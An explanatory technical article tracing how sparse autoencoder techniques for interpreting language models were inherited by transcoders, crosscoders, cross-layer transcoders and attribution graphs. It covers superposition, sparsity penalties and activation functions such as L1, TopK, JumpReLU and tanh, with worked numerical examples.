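# What transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs inherited from sparse autoencoders

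## Sparse autoencoders and the tools built around them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs by breaking the networks into parts a person can understand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these parts. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or legal terms. Two papers from September and October 2023 brought the method into wide use. From 2024, researchers built on it to develop transcoders, crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders, and the attribution graphs they use to trace a model's computation on a single prompt.

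By then, researchers had built training code, labelling methods and visual interfaces for SAEs, and had a usual set of measurements for them. How much of this the newer methods could reuse depends on what an SAE does, which depends on how a language model stores information.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Attention heads move information between token positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP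 (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It maps the stream to a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back down. The entries of the wider vector are called neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

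Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small model that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better as units of study. Rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

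The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, though an active feature will then make others look slightly active. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because few are active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five,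 as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The counting argument, at least, is general. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that once features outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out giving each feature its own neuron. It also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, which qualifies everything that follows.

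Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even in models where only one neuron fires at a time. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four equally likely features, exactly one of them present at any time, each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly but must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favors it. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and decompose its activations afterwards.

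### The autoencoder itself

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, the task is to recover that list from many examples. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. The vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed it in the 1990s as an account of how the visual cortex might encode images. SAEs inherited the problem from this work, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for it.

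Classical dictionary learning runs a search for each new vector, and the exact version of that search is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a weaker method that can handle billions of examples. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already applied it to a transformer in an interim report. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should have about the same power.

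An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector f of feature activations, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of E detects one feature. The matching column of D, a vector of length one, is the direction that the feature writes. Training minimises the loss

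L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total feature activation, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. L1 is meant only to reduce the number of active features, but it also shrinks the activations that remain, so later work devised several alternatives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, still gives the objective in this form, with a general sparsity term in place of L1.

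In this invented example of the arithmetic, the activation vector is x = (1.2, 1.6, 3.0) and the dictionary has four features, one more than the vector's three dimensions. For simplicity, each feature's encoder row equals its decoder vector, b is zero, and every entry of c is −0.1.

| Feature | Vector | Product with x | Activation after offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
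| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.44 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the decoder adds them up: 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 2.9). The squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.48, so the loss is 0.50. Using all four features, with activations of 1.52, 3.8, 0.36 and 1.0, the decoder can rebuild x without any error, but the penalty raises the loss to 0.67. Without the penalty, the four-feature reconstruction would have the lower loss, so training would not favor the sparser one.

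### What the 2023 papers found

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied the results from one 4,096-feature dictionary most closely. Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Activating the feature artificially changed the model's output as expected for an Arabic-script feature, and no single neuron had the same function. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. They chose their showcase features because they were easy to test, so the figures are better evidence of what a feature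 can be like than of what a typical feature is like.

Cunningham and colleagues worked with small multi-layer models, mostly on the residual stream. They compared their features with the output of older decompositions such as principal component analysis (PCA), and the features scored as more interpretable, though the advantage had almost vanished by the final layer. They also tested whether the features do anything. Given a sentence in which Alice hands something to Bob, a model will predict the name "Bob". They changed the name in a second copy of the sentence, recorded the feature activations there, and wrote the differences into the run on the original:

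x′ = x + Σ (new activation − old activation) × feature direction

Patching a fairly small number of SAE features moved the prediction towards the changed name, while the same shift took more patches with PCA components. The formula adds only a difference to x, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place and does not distort the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the same precaution, but add that even a clean edit only supports claims about the edit itself, and that explaining what the unmodified model does takes further evidence.

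### The parts that existed by mid-2024

By mid-2024, a newcomer to sparse autoencoders could use the objective above, a training recipe, libraries that implemented it, a method for labeling features with a language model, pages for viewing features, and a set of metrics.

The training recipe came largely from the appendices of Bricken and colleagues. They collected activations from 40 million stretches of text, shuffled them so that each batch drew on many contexts, and trained on 8 billion vectors without repeating any. Their most characteristic step was to restart dead features, which are features that stop firing during training. At four set points, they looked for features that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps and reset each one to the direction of an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The two 2023 papers differed on whether to "tie" the weights, which means using the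 same vector to detect a feature and to write it. Cunningham and colleagues tied them, which halves the memory. Bricken and colleagues let the two vectors differ, because a detector that is tilted away from similar features confuses them less often. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated their work and measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two vectors (1 would mean the same direction), which favours the untied version. The choice mattered later because tying is of no use in a dictionary that reads in one place and writes in another.

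Public software libraries soon packaged such recipes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention the libraries dictionary-learning, SAELens and sparsify in *circuit-tracer*. In the acknowledgements of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) thank SAELens's developer, Joseph Bloom, for advice on using and extending the library.

To label features, both 2023 papers used a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised for neurons. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature fires on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In Cunningham and colleagues' sample, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and one described as "actions performed by a subject or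 object" scored −0.11. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on its activations. The resulting features had a higher median score than the real ones, and many of them fired on one particular token, which is easy to describe. However, the real features did better with human raters and on a test based on output tokens. A good automated score therefore shows that a description fits the feature, but not that the model learned anything worth describing.

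People who want to judge a feature for themselves use a dashboard. To make one, software runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the feature's activations into bands from weak to strong, and shows sample passages from each band. The dashboard also lists the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for every feature in 90 dictionaries, and the website Neuronpedia offers them for many models.

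The metrics need more care, because all the later methods report them. L0 is the average number of features active per token; in the worked example it is 2. Reconstruction error is the first term of the loss. Neither reveals whether the lost part of the activation mattered to the model, so researchers also splice the reconstruction into the running model in place of the real activation and measure how much worse its predictions become. The usual yardstick is the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

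share of loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss after deletion − original loss)

The 4,096-feature dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% by this measure, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Both numbers overstate how well the dictionaries work, because deleting an MLP outright is a very bad baseline. Bricken and colleagues report reaching similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP from scratch. They looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, found none, and used several proxies together with reading features by eye. More recently, Lamsiyah and colleagues still want reconstruction, the recovery of known structure and the preservation of the model's behaviour reported as separate results.

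### What each successor reads and predicts

The successors keep the two-part form and change its ends.

| Dictionary | In one sentence | As a diagram, starting from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | It reads the activations at one site and predicts those same activations. | stream at 5 → features → stream at 5 |
| Transcoder | It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. | input of MLP 5 → features → output of MLP 5 |
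| Crosscoder | It reads activations from several layers, or several models, and predicts all of them from one shared set of features. | streams at 5, 6, 7 → features → streams at 5, 6, 7 |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts a contribution to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. | stream at 5 → features → outputs of MLPs 5, 6, 7, … |

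Hanna and colleagues define both SAEs and transcoders with a single pair of equations, almost identical to those above, in which the target vector can differ from the input vector. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) instead treats both as special cases of the crosscoder. The algebra allows either view, but the change of target has large consequences. An SAE describes what is present at some point in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of computation, so a researcher can put it in place of the MLP it imitates.

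Attribution graphs depend on that substitution. They are analyses run on such dictionaries, not another kind of dictionary. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with CLT features, run one prompt, and compute how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the output. The resulting graph covers only that prompt and includes "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The researchers used CLTs because the graphs were simpler, but they note that the same procedure works with an ordinary transcoder at each layer or even with raw MLP neurons.

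### Kept, adapted, rebuilt

Each part of the SAE toolkit was *kept*, *adapted* or *rebuilt* for a new method, and one method can include parts of all three kinds. A part was kept if it was reused unchanged. L0, for example, counts active features in a transcoder just as it does in an SAE. A part was adapted if it was reused with changes. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty is still an L1 penalty, but Lindsey and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors, since a crosscoder feature has one such vector for every layer. A part was rebuilt if the old one was unsuitable and had to be replaced. A dashboard displays one feature at a time, whereas an attribution graph can hold hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning, so Ameisen and colleagues designed a separate interface for following paths through it.

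## How sparsity penalties and activation functions were passed on

An SAE must keep most of its features at zero on any given token. Designers can enforce this with a penalty in the loss or with the activation function, which turns the encoder's raw scores into feature activations. The 2023 recipe combined an L1 penalty with ReLU. Researchers have since replaced both several times, usually to fix a fault in an earlier version, and many of the replacements carried over to transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs.

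### Shrinkage and three ways around it

The L1 penalty silences weak features, as intended, but it also lowers the strong ones. Researchers call this shrinkage, and a single feature is enough to show it. Suppose the feature's true strength on some token is x, its decoder vector has length one, and the SAE gives it the activation a. The loss is

(x − a)² + λa

Its derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at

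a = x − λ/2

With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 0.8, although the SAE could have reproduced the value exactly. The penalty lowers every active feature by the same 0.2, however strong it is. It also sets features with a true strength below 0.2 to zero, and only this second effect makes the activations sparser.

Scaling the activations back up after training does not fully repair the damage done by the L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the penalty may also make an SAE learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not change, and reports experimental evidence that this happens.

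Later methods avoid shrinkage by changing or removing the sparsity penalty. One option is to add the same penalty λ for each active feature, regardless of its strength. An active feature then contributes (x − a)² + λ to the loss, which is lowest at a = x, and an inactive one contributes x². Activating the feature lowers the loss when x² is greater than λ, so with λ = 0.4 the cut-off is about 0.63, and everything above it keeps its full strength. A second option, TopK, has no penalty. The encoder keeps the k highest-scoring features, and each contributes only (x − a)² to the loss, which is again lowest at a = x.

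The third option is a penalty that levels off, such as (A/B) tanh(Ba). Its slope at zero is A, the same as an L1 penalty with λ = A, but the slope approaches zero as a grows. With A = 0.4 and B = 4, the penalty shrinks a feature of strength 1 by only about 0.0003. The table compares the options for two features at right angles on the same token, one strong and one weak.

| Mechanism | Best activation for x = 1.0 | Best activation for x = 0.3 |
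|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| tanh penalty, A = 0.4, B = 4 | 0.9997 | 0.17 |
| Fixed charge of 0.4 per active feature | 1.0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The tanh penalty nearly removes shrinkage for the strong feature but still takes almost half of the weak one.

### Counting the length of the decoder vector

L1 has another weakness. If an SAE halves all its feature activations and doubles its decoder vectors, the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is half as large. Bricken and colleagues closed this loophole by holding every decoder vector at length one. Anthropic's interpretability team found a better solution and described it in April 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. The new penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector:

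λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Halving an activation and doubling the length of its vector leaves their product unchanged, so the lengths no longer need a constraint. The team considered this the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. This and other adjustments left so few dead features that the team stopped restarting them, though it still listed shrinkage as a problem.

Weighting by length became more useful once a feature had several decoder vectors. The crosscoder penalty uses the sum of their lengths, while Ameisen and colleagues concatenate a CLT feature's vectors and use the length of the result. For a feature that writes a vector of length 3 to one layer and a vector of length 4 to another, the first rule gives 7 and the second gives 5. The second rule penalizes a feature less for spreading its output over many layers. Both rules adapt the same SAE penalty. A later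 CLT method, described below, uses the length of the concatenated vector to rank features, without any penalty.

### From gates to thresholds

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues traced shrinkage to the encoder's double duty. It decides whether a feature is present and also estimates its strength, but only the first task needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE gives the two tasks separate formulas:

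f = 1[g > 0] × ReLU(m)

The gate score g determines whether the feature is on, since the first factor is 1 if g is positive and 0 otherwise. When the feature is on, m is its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of g, so it does not directly affect m.

A step function gives training no gradient, so reconstruction error alone could not train the gate to select which features to switch on. The researchers added a third loss term, which measures how well the gate scores alone could reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step therefore needs up to 50% more compute. To keep the encoder small, g and m share a direction for each feature and differ only in scale and offset.

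The researchers tested Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. They gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to equalise training compute, but the Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. In a small double-blind study, human raters found the features from both kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

Because g and m share a direction, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single score with a cut-off:

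JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Erichson and colleagues had introduced this function in 2019. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the gate and its extra loss term and trained the thresholds directly. Each feature has its own θ, and the loss charges a fixed amount per active feature:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The difficulty is to find a gradient for θ. If θ moves by a tiny amount, then on almost any single token no score crosses it and the loss does not change. Over many tokens, however, some scores do lie next to the threshold, so the *average* loss changes smoothly. Its slope depends on how many scores fall near θ and on how much reconstruction would suffer without them. The researchers estimate this slope from the scores that fall in a narrow window of width ε around θ. In place of the true derivatives with respect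 to θ, training uses these:

- for the count of active features, −1/ε inside the window and 0 outside it
- for the feature's activation, −θ/ε inside the window and 0 outside it

Straight-through estimation replaces a gradient that is zero or undefined with a usable one. A very small ε makes the estimate noisy and a large one makes it biased. The researchers settled on 0.001 for activations they had scaled to a standard size. In this scheme, the penalty acts only on the thresholds, and all the other parameters train only for reconstruction.

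In tests at three depths of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000-feature dictionaries, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. They had a few more features that fired on over 10% of tokens. Such features tended to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

### Fixing the count

With any penalty, the researcher chooses λ and learns afterwards how many features are active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead fixed the number in advance with TopK, an activation function that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had used in their "k-sparse" autoencoders about a decade earlier. On each token, the encoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k.

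A feature that never reaches the top k receives no gradient and stays dead. Gao and colleagues therefore gave dead features a task of their own, which was to reconstruct whatever the live features had missed:

e = x − x̂

ê = Dz

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here z contains the activations of the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512, and α is typically 1/32. A feature counts as dead if it has not fired for about 10 million tokens. The auxiliary loss increases compute by about 10%.

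Gao and colleagues note that TopK's auxiliary loss resembles "ghost grads", an earlier technique from Anthropic. In the February 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tom Conerly reported that ghost grads gave a large benefit on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones, and by April the team had stopped using them. The idea survived in TopK's auxiliary loss and was passed on with it. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) applied a similar loss to features that were underused but not yet dead.

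Both TopK and Gated SAEs improved reconstruction at a given L0, but better reconstruction does not guarantee more interpretable features. In June 2024, Anthropic confirmed that both methods clearly outperformed L1 and performed about equally well. A researcher then scored 100 features without knowing which method had produced them, and found no discernible difference in quality. However, the methods differed in how often their features fired. A TopK SAE with k = 50 had 261 features that fired on more than 1% of tokens, while an L1 SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13. At k = 100, dozens of features fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. At k = 20, even the densest features seemed interpretable, so the team recommended using the better reconstruction to aim for sparser dictionaries.

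TopK gives every token the same number of features, k, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of n tokens, the SAE keeps the n × k largest activations, wherever they occur. In the paper's experiments, some tokens received one feature and others more than 80.

A trained SAE should not give a different answer for a token because of the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection after training with a fixed threshold, which they calculate by taking the smallest surviving activation in each of many batches and averaging:

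θ = average over batches of (smallest positive activation in the batch)

From then on the SAE applies JumpReLU, with one threshold for the whole dictionary where an ordinary JumpReLU SAE has one per feature.

"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" compared BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values of about 16, 32 and 64. It measured both reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level, and mostly better than TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again beat TopK. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level and did less damage to predictions at an L0 of about 16, but JumpReLU did less damage at 32 and 64.

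JumpReLU may also have been undertrained. All the SAEs in the comparison trained on one billion tokens. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, SAEs that use the original JumpReLU procedure need about two billion, and their L0 hardly falls during the first billion. Bussmann and colleagues tuned λ until the sparsity levels roughly matched, but the JumpReLU SAEs could still have been undertrained. They did not test whether people find BatchTopK features easier to interpret. BatchTopK's practical advantage is clearer, because a researcher can set the average L0 directly, without trial runs.

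BatchTopK was later used in crosscoders, where L1 could also make features that two models share look specific to one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason. It reserves 20% of the features for what the two models have in common and sets a higher limit on their activations. The other 80% have a separate, lower limit, so activations of the shared features do not count against it. The selection rule comes from SAEs, while the separate limits were added for comparing models.

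### How tanh came back

Anthropic's CLTs use a tanh sparsity penalty that the company had once abandoned. In February 2024, Adam Jermyn and colleagues tried the penalty on SAEs to fix shrinkage, using the formula (A/B) tanh(Ba). It improved the balance between L0 and recovered loss, often by a wide margin, but the features were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of tokens. Varying A and B did not help, and the team wrote that this specific approach no longer seemed promising.

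The June tests of Gated and TopK SAEs weakened the case against it. Dense features had now appeared with other cures for shrinkage too, and in sufficiently sparse dictionaries they seemed harmless. Anthropic concluded that tanh might not have been as bad as it had thought. In January 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presented a recipe for SAEs and crosscoders that combined tanh with JumpReLU:

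L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λₛ Σ tanh(c fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + pre-activation loss

The target y may differ from the input x, so the formula also works for a transcoder. The default for c is 4, and λₛ rises from zero throughout training. The pre-activation loss applies a very small penalty to features that do not fire, which raises their scores towards the threshold and reduces the number that die. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used the substitute gradient only for the thresholds, but Anthropic let it reach every parameter. Anthropic had not tested these choices separately and asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

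Ameisen and colleagues followed this recipe two months later for their CLTs, keeping JumpReLU and adapting the penalty to many decoder vectors, as described above. They reported that this combination "modestly" outperformed the alternatives on reconstruction error at a given L0, and suspected that other choices could perform comparably well. A multi-laboratory replication described in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supports this modest claim, since JumpReLU worked best for CLTs but took more tuning than TopK. *The Circuits Research Landscape* also warns that the pre-activation loss can keep useless features alive.

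### Sharing a budget across layers

Unlike an SAE at a single site, a CLT needs a way to divide its active features among layers. With a sparsity penalty summed over all layers, training determines the division, whereas ordinary TopK gives each layer the same number of active features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had briefly explored applying a single TopK across all layers, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in detail.

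For each token, Zhuo and colleagues pool the features of all L layers and keep the L × k with the highest scores. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, which approximates how much it would write to the model in total. They also adopt Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, pooling the dead features of all layers in the same way.

The CLTs trained on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base had 360 active features per token in total, an average of ten per layer. Training shifted many of these to the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. Layer 16 averaged 14.4 active features, and the last layer only 0.9.

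| Sparsity mechanism | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a target for L0 | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features and token embeddings, not error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues averaged it over 100 prompts.

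The two TopK rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how active features are selected. Pooling the layers explained slightly more variance and gave a clearly better replacement score. It improved reconstruction in 27 layers but worsened it in the last nine.

The other two rows are weaker evidence. The JumpReLU model did not use the tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues. Its penalty, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target:

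λ × (2 / target) × (L0 − target)²

The slope of this penalty approaches zero near the target, so reconstruction dominates, and the model stalled at 452 features when the target was 360. JumpReLU with tanh might have done better. BatchTopK had the best result during training, with only 26.98% of the variance unexplained, but fell behind when thresholds replaced the batch selection. Zhuo and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each feature, which came out too high for rare features. Bussmann and colleagues had used one common threshold, so the separate thresholds, rather than BatchTopK itself, may have caused the drop.

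### An assumption that every version shares

These repairs all concern how many features are active and how strong they are, but none accounts for a token's position in the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) argues that ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs all assume the number of concepts at each position is drawn from the same distribution, independent of what came before. Even BatchTopK, which lets the number vary between tokens, includes no assumption that it grows as a passage goes on.

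Their measurements on two language models contradict this. The number of dimensions that the activations occupy rose steadily with position, and up to 80% of the variance at a token was predictable from the preceding 500 tokens. The researchers prove that if an SAE allows too few active features for the local geometry, very similar activations can have different sets of active features. They link this to feature splitting. They studied SAEs, but transcoders and CLTs apply the same functions one token at a time, so the argument should apply to them too. It applies most directly to a CLT with exactly 360 active features at every position.

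### Whether anything travelled back

None of these mechanisms clearly began in a successor and then spread to SAEs. The nearest case is Anthropic's JumpReLU training recipe of January 2025. Researchers had used it to train CLTs by March, but most people training SAEs ignored it, partly because it came without code or benchmarks. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recounts that the SAE library SAELens added it later that year. SAEs were much easier to train with this recipe than with the original JumpReLU procedure, and at high L0 they beat BatchTopK SAEs in a test of detecting known concepts from a few features.

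CLT researchers thus adopted the combination before SAE users did, but both of its main parts came from SAEs. The origin of its pre-activation loss is less certain, because Anthropic introduced it for SAEs and crosscoders together. Pooling across layers arose with CLTs, but it serves no purpose in an SAE that reads a single layer.

In the table, "origin" means the source of the sparsity mechanism, not of the whole method.

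| Method | Activation function | Penalty or auxiliary loss | Origin of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 2023 | ReLU | L1, with decoder vectors of length one | Sparse dictionary learning |
| SAE, April 2024 | ReLU | L1 weighted by decoder length | Adapted from the 2023 SAE |
| Gated SAE, 2024 | Gate × ReLU | L1 on the gate, plus a second reconstruction | New for SAEs, after gated linear units |
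| TopK SAE, 2024 | TopK | Auxiliary loss for dead features | k-sparse autoencoders and ghost grads |
| Transcoder, 2024 | ReLU | L1 | Kept from SAEs |
| JumpReLU SAE, 2024 | JumpReLU | Fixed charge per active feature | Adapted from Gated SAEs |
| Crosscoder, 2024 | ReLU | L1 weighted by summed decoder lengths | Adapted from the April 2024 SAE |
| BatchTopK SAE, 2024 | BatchTopK, then JumpReLU after training | Auxiliary loss for dead features | Adapted from TopK SAEs |
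| Anthropic's SAEs and crosscoders, January 2025 | JumpReLU | tanh weighted by decoder length, plus pre-activation loss | Two SAE mechanisms combined |
| CLT of Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | JumpReLU | tanh weighted by joined decoder length | Adapted from the January 2025 recipe |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | JumpReLU | Squared distance from a target L0 | Adapted from JumpReLU SAEs |
| Delta-Crosscoder, 2026 | BatchTopK with two budgets | No L1 | Adapted from BatchTopK SAEs |
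| Cross-Layer TopK, 2026 | TopK over all layers | Auxiliary loss, pooled over layers | Adapted from TopK SAEs |

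## Transcoders, which changed what the dictionary predicts

The first transcoders kept the ReLU activation function and L1 penalty of the 2023 SAEs and changed only what the dictionary predicts. Anthropic researchers had already proposed this change in January 2024 as "predicting future activations", and an SAE software library supported it under the name "MLP stretchers". Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda were the first to explore it in detail, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They wanted to trace how features in one layer of a model activate features in later layers, which SAEs are poorly suited to.

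### One change to the loss

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder formulas as an SAE, though Dunefsky and colleagues do not subtract the offset b from the input of either. The training losses differ in one term:

SAE: L = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Transcoder: L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

SAE(x) and TC(x) are the outputs of the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder. For the transcoder, x is the MLP's input. Both use the same sparsity penalty.

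The new target matters because the MLP is nonlinear. Suppose an SAE feature adds 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If the rest of the residual stream has brought that input to 3, the neuron's output rises by 1, but if it has brought the input to −3, the output stays at zero. The feature's effect therefore depends on everything else that is active, and a typical SAE feature affects many neurons.

A researcher can still measure the effect on one prompt, by changing the feature or taking a gradient, but the result may not hold for other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish surname feature that activates another feature after an MLP. From one prompt, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fires without activating it.

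A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, including its nonlinearity. It has its own ReLU, but this acts on each feature separately, and each feature has one encoder vector for the input and one decoder vector for the output. This makes the connections between features easy to calculate.

### How one feature contributes to another

Take feature i in an early transcoder and feature j in a later one, at the same token position. If feature j is active, its ReLU leaves the score unchanged, so its activation is

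fⱼ = eⱼ · x′ + cⱼ

Here eⱼ is the feature's encoder vector, cⱼ is its offset, and x′ is the residual stream at the later MLP. Since the stream is a sum of everything written to it so far, the dot product splits into one term for each contribution. The term for the early MLP is eⱼ · MLP(x). Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP gives

eⱼ · MLP(x) ≈ f₁(d₁ · eⱼ) + f₂(d₂ · eⱼ) + … + fₘ(dₘ · eⱼ) + b · eⱼ

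where d₁ to dₘ are the early transcoder's decoder vectors. The contribution of feature i to feature j is therefore

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation fᵢ the input-dependent factor because it varies with the prompt, and the dot product the input-invariant factor because it depends only on the trained weights.

For example, if feature i has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The dot product is the same on every prompt, but the activation can change. An activation of 6 would make the contribution 3, and an activation of zero would make it zero. A contribution of 1 does not guarantee that feature j fires. If all the other terms add up to −3, feature j's score is −2 and the ReLU sets it to zero.

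The formula is also approximate. It is only as accurate as the transcoder, and it leaves out the early feature's indirect effects through the layers in between. Transformers also rescale the stream before each MLP by an amount that varies with the input. The researchers treat this scale as a constant on a given prompt. It is the same for every feature that writes to the stream at a given position, so it does not affect which of them contributes most.

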